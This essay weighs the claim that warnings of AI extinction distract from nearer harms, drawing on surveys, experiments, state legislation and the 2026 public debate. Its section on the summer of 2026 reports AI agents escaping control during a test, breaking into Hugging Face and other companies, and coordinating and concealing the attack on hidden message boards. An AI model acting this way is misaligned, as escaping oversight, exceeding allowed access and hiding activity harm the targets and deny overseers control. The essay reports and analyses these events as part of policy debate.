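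The argument that talk of catastrophe is a waste depends on facts that can change. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) bases its case for putting present harms first on the lack of any sign of self-improving AI sixty years after the idea was proposed. That point was reasonable for a long time, but it is much weaker now that AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors.

### Two camps

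In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just started working on AI safety, said that people in AI ethics and AI safety "despise each other". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, thinks this is overstated, but closer to the truth than it should be. AI ethics, in this usage, covers problems such as biased software, deepfakes, privacy and AI's energy use. AI safety is mainly about AI that becomes powerful enough to compete with humanity for control.

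*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the grievances of both camps. People in AI ethics complain that companies fired some of their colleagues for raising problems and now invest heavily in safety. They also think the safety camp has been better at recruiting students and placing sympathetic people in government. People in AI safety complain that their opponents call them alarmist, pseudo-religious or racist instead of answering their arguments.

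The work's main purpose is to show that this division is false. Both groups think technology companies rarely take their responsibilities seriously, and they blame competition and weak accountability. Many people hold views from both groups. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *Time* in August 2023, Brauner and Chan argued that solving current problems could help prevent extinction. For example, a law that lets outside auditors examine a model would help them check whether it is racially biased and whether it gives instructions for making nerve gas.

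However, one disagreement is substantive. People in AI safety generally think that sufficiently advanced AI could escape human control, while people in AI ethics think this is very unlikely or impossible for the foreseeable future. More civil debate won't settle this disagreement, and most of the argument about priorities follows from it.

Häggström expected to find each camp telling the other to be quiet, but such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics camp. He acknowledges that he works mainly on safety. One would also expect this imbalance whichever camp is right, because someone who fears extinction can still regard bias as a real but smaller problem, while someone who considers extinction a fantasy has good reason to want people to stop discussing it.

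Häggström also suggests that attention to one field might either draw attention away from a neighbouring field or bring more to it. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories about AI each month, 20 on extinction and 80 on nearer problems. If the number on extinction rises to 50 and the total stays the same, stories on nearer problems fall to 50. But if excitement about extinction raises the total to 140, they rise to 90. The distraction claim assumes that the total is fixed, or nearly so.

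### The finite pool of worry

Psychologists have studied a similar assumption about emotions, known as the finite pool of worry. This is the hypothesis that concern about one risk leaves less for other risks. The psychologist Elke Weber developed it in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. A study of Argentine farmers found that those who became more concerned about the climate became less concerned about politics. Concern about climate change also fell in Britain and the United States during the recession that began in 2008.

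The Covid-19 pandemic gave researchers an unusually good test of whether one worry displaces another, because a new and frightening danger arrived almost everywhere at once. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. If worry is finite, climate change should have seemed less serious to them after three months of lockdown.

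Covid hardly displaced concern about climate change. Three of four measures of how serious people thought climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, its perceived seriousness for "you and your family" fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. People became very slightly more convinced that the climate was changing and that humans were responsible. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent chose Covid.

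Over the same period, people talked about the climate much less. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145 per cent of British tweets with a location attached in the year before the pandemic, and in 0.064 per cent from March to August 2020. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that people in the United States shared 80 per cent less climate content on Facebook as the virus spread.

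Evensen and colleagues asked people whether climate change was real and serious, but people can keep believing that it is while worrying about it less. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, did ask about worry, in the United States, Italy and China, and got a similar result. As Covid took hold, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. The researchers, who included Weber, the originator of the hypothesis, suggest that people may have a finite pool of attention rather than of worry.

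One danger may even make people more alert to others. In autumn 2023, Błaszczyk and Dyczek surveyed 2,014 Ukrainians about the war and about extreme weather linked to climate change (*Beyond the finite pool of worry*, 2025). Among those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56 per cent were highly concerned about extreme weather, compared with 44 per cent of those it had affected least. This does not prove that war makes people worry about the climate, because some people are generally anxious and some tend to choose the highest rating on any survey question.

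The evidence is mixed. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite experiments in which mentioning Covid or Russian aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policy, and a Norwegian study that found a small drop in climate concern during the pandemic. People seem able to worry more as new threats appear, but probably not without limit.

This research supports Buolamwini's argument more than it might appear to, because she was writing about resources and legislative attention, and the pandemic did displace attention. But Covid took over daily life as talk of AI and extinction never has. The dangers of extinction and biased software also come from the same technology, so a frightening story about one could remind people of the other.

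### Headlines about extinction

Two political scientists in Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), tested the distraction claim most directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people between February and June 2024: the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose hypotheses to fit the results.

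Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in how they were written.

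Participants then rated the dangers in up to three ways: whether AI was capable of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. They rated likelihood and impact on a ten-point scale, and capability on a five-point scale in Study 1 and on both scales in Study 3. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
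|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | +0.28* | – | +0.25* (five-point), +0.31 (ten-point) |
| AI can cause immediate harm | +0.18* | – | +0.12 (five-point), +0.14 (ten-point) |
| Immediate harm is likely | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the 69 hypotheses they had registered. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three of 69 tests would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance.

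As intended, the headlines made readers more inclined to think that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. If the distraction claim applied to these readers, the numbers in the other three rows should be negative. Six of the seven numbers are positive, though most are too small to distinguish from zero. In Study 1, reading about extinction also made people significantly more likely to think that AI could cause immediate harm.

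The exception is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, when people rated how much immediate harms would matter. After the adjustment, its P value was 0.051, too close to the 0.05 threshold to ignore the result. A test for the same effect in Study 3 showed a rise of 0.11. The reported P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 in either direction, so Study 3 is compatible with a small drop but hard to reconcile with one as large as in Study 2.

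The question about impact may also have failed to measure impact. Participants gave existential and immediate harms roughly the same score, but someone picturing the death of everyone on Earth would not rate it about as significant as misinformation. Some participants may have been rating how seriously they took each idea. If so, we can learn little from either the drop or the rise.

Ratings of this kind have a more basic limit, which is that participants can rate every danger highly, while a minister with one slot in the legislative timetable has to choose. The control group also read no headlines at all, whereas critics fear that stories about extinction *replace* stories about bias. The experiments therefore show that reading about extinction doesn't reliably make people care less about nearer harms, but they can't show what happens when an editor has room for only one story.

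Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, responded to Hoes and Gilardi's paper by saying he had been wrong about the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from nearer problems. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the opinions of individuals, which the paper had studied, from the coalitions of advocates that influence policy. He didn't think the claim had proved true of the coalitions either.

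### Summits, grants and laws

In late 2023 Grunewald, whose work Häggström summarises, took the first systematic look at institutions. He checked what happened to the ethics camp after that spring's open letters and headlines, using Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and new policies.

Almost all of these measures of attention and funding went up. Searches for leading ethics researchers and organisations held steady or rose, and the researchers gained followers faster than before. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, roughly four times the annual amount of its 2021 grant, which was $570,000 over five years. In November ten American foundations announced that they would spend more than $200 million on AI's current effects.

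President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as with the most powerful models. The best evidence that talk of catastrophe distracts from nearer problems came a few days later, at the British government's AI Safety Summit. Three of its four round tables about risks were on subjects related to extinction, and the fourth was on democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with the nearer harms.

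These figures rule out an immediate collapse in support for the ethics camp, but not much more. ChatGPT had made people more interested in AI, which would have raised most of the numbers with or without warnings about extinction. They might have risen further without the warnings. Grunewald also had only a few months of data, and foundations often take that long to decide on a grant.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, analysed the distraction argument premise by premise. In their reconstruction, the argument holds that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet, and that together these effects draw attention away from present harms. They asked whether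 each effect was happening, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

They found the causes hardest to establish. Investment in generative AI had grown almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for that growth than fear of extinction. Executives were certainly prominent in the debate, as they had been in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the dangers. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, California's governor, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risks from large models. He objected that SB 1047 overlooked the dangers of smaller models.

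Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument that talk of catastrophe displaces nearer problems is largely unsupported, but they accept that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about bias may want developers to spend their time removing prejudice from the training data, which someone worried about losing control of AI may consider useless. One of the team works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the letter calling for a pause. Their reconstruction also relies heavily on what companies do. Buolamwini's basic point, that legislators have limited time, doesn't depend on any of those four effects.

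Recent state legislation in the United States bears on this question. State legislators introduced fewer than 200 bills on AI in 2023, more than 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later*, count roughly 100 new laws in 38 states in 2025. Most dealt with concrete matters such as protecting children and consumers, or how state agencies may use AI. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, reports that the states had passed more than 100 other AI laws by July 2026.

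Concern about extinction does not seem to have kept state legislators from addressing other problems with AI. Three states have passed laws aimed at catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. California and New York passed theirs in 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026 with a law that will also require independent audits from 2028. In 2026 alone, legislators in 34 states introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots, and at least a dozen became law, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*. The three catastrophic-risk laws make up less than 2 per cent of the roughly 200 AI laws that states passed over the two years.

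Counting bills gives a minor rule about deepfakes the same weight as a sweeping civil rights law, so a count could hide a loss. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* notes that broad bills covering many industries, already uncommon, became rarer still in 2026, while narrow ones multiplied. Even if this shift leaves nearer harms with only small remedies, as a critic might argue, it is difficult to see why fear of extinction would produce separate bills for health care, hiring and pricing software. Brennen describes a more obvious pressure: the Trump administration and members of Congress have been trying to stop states from passing AI laws at all.

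Opposition to regulation affects both people worried about bias and people worried about catastrophe. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, including its sections on bias and on dangerous models. Both camps lost provisions because of that opposition, and neither had taken anything from the other.

Britain offers a better example for the critics. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A public body thus dropped a nearer problem to concentrate on graver ones. But ministers were thinking mostly of weapons, cyberattacks and crime, so the case is clearer evidence that concern about security can displace work on fairness than that fear of extinction can.

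There is less evidence about whether talk of catastrophe diverts research money. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged $500 million over five years for work on AI's effects on areas such as jobs, education and democracy. That sum is hard to compare with spending on extinction risk, because much of that spending happens inside companies that don't publish the figures. A good study would follow individual funders and committees over several years to see whether those that took up extinction risk cut back their work on other problems.

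### Which remedies people will discuss

Even if the warnings take no time or money from other problems, they could narrow what people are willing to do about the problem they describe. Daniel Sarewitz, an American scholar of science policy, made this argument about the climate in *It's the End of the World as We Prefer It*. He was responding to a magazine profile of Paul Kingsnorth, an English environmentalist who had moved to rural Ireland to wait for civilisation to collapse.

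Sarewitz began by listing disasters he expected over the next twenty years, including floods, epidemics, failed harvests and civil wars. All of them would probably happen, he wrote, even without climate change. Warming would make many of them worse, but usually no one could say by how much. People who see climate change as the apocalypse treat each disaster as further proof of a single cause with a single cure, which is to stop burning fossil fuels. Sarewitz thought this conviction made people much less willing to tolerate other opinions or consider other remedies.

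Suppose a river floods a town because of unusually heavy rain, blocked drains and houses built on the flood plain. Someone who blames only the climate will demand cuts in emissions, which would take decades to protect the town, whereas clearing the drains would help next winter.

Sarewitz complained that the apocalyptic view cannot be falsified, because everything that goes wrong confirms it. His own claim is easier to check, starting with adaptation, meaning measures such as drains and sea walls that reduce the harm from a changing climate. The taboo he describes did exist. In 1992 Al Gore, then a US senator, called faith in adaptation "a kind of laziness". In 2007 Sarewitz and three colleagues, including Roger Pielke, published an article in *Nature* calling for an end to the taboo.

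The timing doesn't fit his argument well, though, because resistance to adaptation was strongest in the 1990s, when public alarm about the climate was fairly low, and faded as alarm grew. The Paris Agreement has a global goal on adaptation, and by 2025, according to UNEP, 172 countries had at least one national plan, policy or strategy for it. But developing countries received about $26 billion in public finance for adaptation from abroad in 2023, and UNEP estimates they will need at least $310 billion a year by 2035. Rich countries' reluctance to pay explains that gap better than any unwillingness to discuss adaptation.

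Gore resisted adaptation because he feared that money and effort spent on it would divert people from cutting emissions. In 2013 he wrote that he had been wrong not to see the need for both. Fewer remedies were considered because people who cared about one saw the others as competitors. Critics now make the same kind of distraction argument about AI and extinction.

Scientists mostly avoided research into reflecting sunlight back into space to cool the planet until 2006, when the Nobel prize-winning chemist Paul Crutzen argued for studying it because he despaired of governments cutting emissions fast enough. In his case, alarm widened the range of responses he thought worth studying. Asayama and colleagues feared a similar effect when they warned that climate deadlines could push governments towards such schemes. Yet many of the scholars who have called on governments since 2022 not to fund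 the technology are also deeply alarmed about the climate, and one of their worries is that it would weaken the effort to stop burning fossil fuels.

An experiment could test whether alarm or a focus on a single cause narrows the range of policies people will consider. Researchers would give everyone the same facts about flooding, describe them to half the participants as the approach of the apocalypse, and independently vary whether the text names one cause or several. Participants would then mark which of ten measures, from sea walls and reactors to a carbon tax, a government should at least consider. Sarewitz would be right if apocalyptic language alone shortened people's lists, and wrong if it didn't. If only the single-cause text shortened them, he should instead criticize the belief in a single remedy, which people can hold without being alarmed.

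Voting records would provide a tougher test, because votes have consequences. Researchers would have to compare legislators who support the same emissions cuts but differ in how apocalyptically they talk. If Sarewitz is right, the more apocalyptic ones should vote more often against flood defences, new reactors and research into cooling the planet. Researchers would also need to exclude legislators who opposed nuclear power before they mentioned the climate, since alarm about warming can't have caused their opposition.

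## The argument about AI from 2015 to 2026

The public argument about AI began with a fairly practical open letter, which the Future of Life Institute released eleven days before the Doomsday Clock moved in January 2015. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many leading researchers signed it. The letter doesn't mention extinction, though people now tend to remember it as a prophecy of doom. The signatories wrote that AI could do a great deal of good and that researchers should make it reliable as well as powerful. An attached document listed problems to work on, such as the law on driverless cars and how to prove that a program does what its designers intended. Musk gave $10 million, and that summer the institute made grants to 37 research teams.

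### Demons and Mars

In October 2014, Elon Musk said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that with AI "we are summoning the demon". The best-known reply came in March 2015 from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, who said he worried about evil AI no more than he worried about overpopulation on Mars. He thought lost jobs deserved the attention instead, so the argument that fear of evil AI distracts from more pressing problems is about as old as the public debate.

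Ng's joke implies that it is too early to worry, since nobody needs to plan for crowds on an empty planet. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered in a 2019 book that a better comparison would be planning to move the human race to Mars without working out what anyone would breathe. His answer is close to Risbey's test of urgency. Whether it is too early to work on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as how far off the danger is.

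In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that the experts did not consider superintelligence a threat to humanity. He had asked 193 fellows of the main American AI society when they expected it, and 80 replied. None said within ten years, 7.5 per cent said in ten to twenty-five years, and the rest said later or never. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in November that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not how dangerous it would be. A researcher could expect it in 2060 and still fear it. They cited an earlier survey that had asked about danger, in which more than half of respondents saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity.

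Etzioni's respondents seem to have been right about the first ten years, which ended in September 2026 without a machine that clearly surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. But his headline did not follow from their answers.

The debate stayed mostly among specialists until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In May 2023 the heads of three AI companies and hundreds of researchers signed a single 22-word sentence on the risk of extinction from AI. Critics called it alarmism. Yann LeCun wrote that discussing the safety of superhuman AI was premature until somebody had a basic design for AI as clever as a dog. In July more than 1,300 people signed a letter from BCS, the British professional body for computing, describing AI as a force for good rather than an existential threat.

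The one-sentence statement gave no probability or date, so it was alarmist only if the risk is too small to be a priority for anyone. It also proposed no measures, so it was easy to sign but hard to act on. LeCun may still be right that nobody can build an artificial dog, but the AI agents that broke into other companies' computers in 2026 needed safety work.

### Four positions in 2025

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He also advised them to be suspicious when large established companies ask for safety rules, because the rules might protect those companies from competitors. The second point is reasonable and justifies examining a proposed rule closely, but Vance used it mainly to argue for fewer rules.

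Two much longer documents appeared within two weeks of each other that April. "AI 2027", by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three others, describes, month by month, how AI systems could take over the work of improving AI. In one of its two endings, a superintelligence kills nearly everyone in mid-2030 with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. The year in the title was the modal estimate, meaning the single most likely year, for AI to reach the critical level of ability. The median estimates, the dates by which the authors thought this as likely as not to have happened, were somewhat later. The title doesn't show that distinction, and many readers thought the document forecast the end of the world for 2027.

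Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton published "AI as Normal Technology" in the same month. They compared AI to electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked because owners first had to redesign them. They expected hospitals, courts and firms to adopt AI at a similar pace, which would leave time to find and correct problems. They considered catastrophe from an AI with the wrong goals speculative, and preferred measures that make society more resilient to many kinds of failure. Their position was pragmatic and came with detailed proposals, at a time when the debate was supposedly a shouting match. However, it depends heavily on adoption being slow, and an agent that can act on the internet by itself doesn't need institutions to reorganize first.

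In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argued for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The book is the clearest candidate for catastrophism in the AI debate because its title presents total catastrophe as nearly certain. But the prediction is conditional on someone building superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares are not fatalists, since they insist that people can still choose not to build it.

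### A resignation in September

Events overtook this debate in the summer of 2026. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article for The Nation, Futrelle (2026) describes a "cockroach summer", in which each incident turned out to have others behind it. In late July OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its agents had broken into four companies, and Meta disclosed that its agents had broken into one. In a 91-page report published in August, outside researchers brought in by OpenAI found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the Hugging Face attack, and then tried to cover it up, on secret message boards they had built themselves.

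On 7 or 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic who had worked at OpenAI, announced that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, not fake. His reason was that people who see the hazards carry on because they fear a competitor will go faster.

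Resignations of this kind had happened before, but this time senior colleagues who were staying agreed with the person who left. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend), estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent in a post that drew over 37 million views. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that concern increased with employees' seniority. Marks also said researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

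Coxon made two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the people building AI privately believe it could kill everyone by about 2030. Coxon was in a position to know what they believed, and Hubinger and Marks largely confirmed his account. He also said that executives soften their language in public to sound sensible. If so, the speakers with the most to lose have been toning down their warnings, the reverse of the spiral in which a scientist exaggerates hers to overcome her listeners' doubts. Coxon's second claim is that the fear is justified, and his few years of training models give him much less authority on that question.

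### How would it happen, and who left the door open?

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI companies, defended Coxon against false stories about his career. He also thought Coxon's evidence about the companies' state of mind was valuable. But when Coxon told CNN that the human species might not be here in five years, Marcus objected that nobody had shown how this would happen. He wrote that even if machines became superintelligent and wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how they would kill every last person. He found the explanation in Yudkowsky and Soares's book unconvincing.

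It is fair to ask people who warn of an AI catastrophe how it would happen, but the question puts them in an awkward position. Without a scenario they haven't made their case, yet when they offer one, as in "AI 2027", critics treat it as science fiction. They usually answer that a novice playing a chess champion can predict that he will lose without predicting the moves. The analogy helps only up to a point, because the novice knows that champions have beaten novices thousands of times, whereas nobody has a record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence. The lack of a convincing route to catastrophe is a reason to doubt a high estimate of the risk, but it does little to support an estimate close to zero.

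Philip Ball asked where Hubinger's figure came from. In his first article on the affair, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), he accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but complained about the interviewers. When CNN asked Coxon what scenario would lead to extinction, Coxon cited the summer's hacking. Ball thought the interviewer should then have asked whether Coxon had any other evidence. He was just as scornful of hype about AI's benefits, such as a prediction by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade.

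Ball also argued that talk of AI "going rogue" moves the blame from a company to its product. He quoted the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. She thought staff could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. Futrelle drew the opposite conclusion from the same incident and called people who were still unmoved "AI risk deniers".

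Mitchell and Futrelle disagree more about how to describe the incident than about the facts. People left an opening, and 1,200 agents used it and hid what they had done. An off switch offers little protection if nobody notices that it is needed. But Futrelle concedes that the agents showed no superhuman intelligence, so the incident is strong evidence of poor control and weak evidence about extinction. His word "deniers" comes from the climate debate, but there are few settled findings about AI and extinction to deny.

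Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, made a stronger version of Ball's complaint after an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. He argued that the real danger was mundane and that the laboratories' fixation on a coming "machine god" was making it worse. If so, concern about superintelligence would be crowding out attention to ordinary security within a single company. To establish this, someone would have to compare the ordinary security of laboratories that worry a lot about superintelligence with that of laboratories that don't, including Meta, which also had a break-in and whose former chief AI scientist was the field's most prominent sceptic.

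Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argued that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with any threat from AI. He thought a single law for AI made no more sense than a single regulator for everything that uses it, because an AI tool in a hospital raises different problems from one in an army. In support, he cited both Donald Trump and Lina Khan, a competition regulator under Biden.

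Lind is persuasive about hospitals and armies, but he takes Khan's position further than she did. She wrote that companies have no exemption from existing law and that new efforts should go ahead "alongside enforcing existing laws", which is an argument for doing both. Existing law also mostly punishes people after the harm is done. That is adequate for a defective chatbot but not for extinction, which would leave no court to hear the case, so Lind's position is sound only if extinction is as unlikely as his title implies.

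Some of the backlash to Coxon received organised support. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) reported that industry insiders and political groups were promoting claims that the warnings were a paid influence campaign. He acknowledged that well-funded groups were also promoting the warnings.

### Pinker and Alexander

The longest exchange of the autumn was between Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who co-wrote "AI 2027", and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, who had doubted such scenarios since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on 20 September. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling staged debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He apologised for any offence but stood by his view that most of the "doomer" scenarios were preposterous, starting with the old thought experiment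 of an AI that turns human bodies into paperclips.

Pinker first argues that people who warn about AI treat intelligence as a single quantity, like voltage, that rises from mice to people to machines and ends in omniscience. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others. It also needs knowledge of the world that it can get only by observing and experimenting, so a machine that thinks a million times faster than a biologist would still have to wait for cells to grow.

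Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that his argument didn't require omniscience. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, he argued, and later models will be more intelligent still and will at some point surpass people. He accepted that progress must level off eventually, but saw no reason for it to do so just below the human level. He also cited research which finds that mental abilities tend to go together in people, in rats and across species. AI models show the same pattern, in that those that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in either.

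Alexander then went through Pinker's own forecasts. In 2022 the two had joined an argument about whether larger models would stop making silly mistakes, such as failing to add one trophy to two. Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 easily solved the trophy problem. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially. Alexander noted that by October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Rode and Fischbeck wanted doomsayers to build a public record of smaller forecasts, and Alexander in effect applied their advice to a sceptic. Alexander has been right about how capable AI would become, and Pinker has been wrong.

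Pinker's second argument, set out in *Enlightenment Now*, is that intelligence is different from the desire for power. Evolution gave people both, but engineers can build a system that is good at solving problems and has no wish to dominate anyone. Pinker was still pressing the question in late November, as the page for a podcast interview with him shows (Shermer, 2026, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*). Alexander's side replies that developers train AI instead of designing it line by line, and that training can produce goals nobody intended. The summer's break-ins partly support this reply, because nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they didn't need a lust for power to do it. But an agent can break into a company without wanting to get rid of its staff.

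Pinker and Alexander also disagree about how much machines depend on people. Robbins (2026) summarises the disagreement in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard in the novelist's voice. Pinker is reassured that AI runs on chips and electricity that people supply, while Alexander expects people to hand over those supplies voluntarily because AI will manage them better. They could both be right if their claims apply to different decades.

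Alexander has put the chance that AI will drive humanity extinct at between one in five and one in three. In his long answer of 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) dismissed such estimates as "moods with decimal points". A 2022 survey suggests that his criticism has some merit. Nolan reports that the typical AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, but a 10 per cent chance when the question specified losing control of AI. The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. Different researchers answered the two questions, which may explain some of the gap, but an estimate that can double when the wording changes is a poor measure of the risk.

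Pinker is less careful with dates. He quoted the ending of "AI 2027" and then reminded readers that 2027, the year its authors considered most likely, was about six weeks away. But in the passage he quoted, humanity dies in mid-2030.

A little multiplication shows where the real disagreement lies. For AI to cause extinction, it has to become much more capable than people, act against them, and succeed in killing them all. With invented figures, a worried reader might put the chances at

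0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 27 per cent,

which is inside Alexander's range, and a sceptic might put them at

0.5 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.125 per cent.

If the sceptic accepts everything Alexander says about rising intelligence and changes the first figure to 0.9, his total rises only to 0.225 per cent. Pinker's failed forecasts were all about the first step, and he could admit them all without becoming much more worried. Alexander could fairly answer that the steps are connected, because a far more capable machine is also more likely to succeed. Even so, the machine's motives and means matter more to the disagreement than its intelligence does, and there is less evidence about them.

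Robbins noticed that the two men agree about policy more than their tone suggests. Both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it. Neither wants to ban it outright, although Alexander would accept a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if alignment research fails. Pinker's list of safeguards includes making companies pay for the harm they do, and Alexander wants limits on computing power. In September Pinker had also suggested that any bets between them should be on checkable predictions, and Alexander's reply consisted partly of old predictions he had checked. They more or less agreed on this method, but did not settle on a bet in the many thousands of words they wrote afterward.

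### What Americans told pollsters

Pollsters asked Americans about AI in three national polls between 18 September and 8 October. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow development but not stop it. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked more pointed questions. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked about the speed of AI development and what the government should prioritise. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported the answers in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

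| Poll | What it asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
| Quinnipiac | Greater concern: people using AI to harm humanity, or autonomous AI agents harming it | People 52%, agents 33% |
| Quinnipiac | Requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
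| AP-NORC | The speed of AI's development | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| AP-NORC | Importance of the government ensuring that AI stays under human control | "Extremely" or "very" important: about 80% |

Not all of the 73 per cent who were concerned about human survival expect extinction. The question asked about what "could potentially" happen, so somebody who put the chance at 1 per cent might reasonably be "somewhat concerned". The question on safety standards is better than many of its kind because it includes a drawback, though a mild one. It might have drawn less support if it had mentioned higher prices or an advantage for China.

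The AP-NORC respondents favored some goals over others, though people asked about importance usually call everything important. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, notes that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers, and about as many wanted it to prioritize human control. Only about half wanted it to prioritize promoting innovation, and slightly fewer competing with China, Trump's main reason for opposing a slowdown.

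Quinnipiac also offered four options for what the companies should do. Thirty per cent chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent chose slowing down. Many more people were therefore concerned about survival than wanted the work to stop. This is hard to reconcile with Cass's description of a battle that leaves no room in the middle, at least among the public.

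The alarm also left some opinions largely unchanged. In September 53 per cent of respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their own daily lives, about the same share as in Quinnipiac's March poll, before the break-ins and the resignation. People may have thought of extinction as separate from their daily lives, or they may already have made up their minds about AI.

### Inspectors and bills

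In July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter calling for tools that would let the industry slow down deliberately. After the break-ins, Anthropic and OpenAI each paused some training while they investigated. OpenAI also told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

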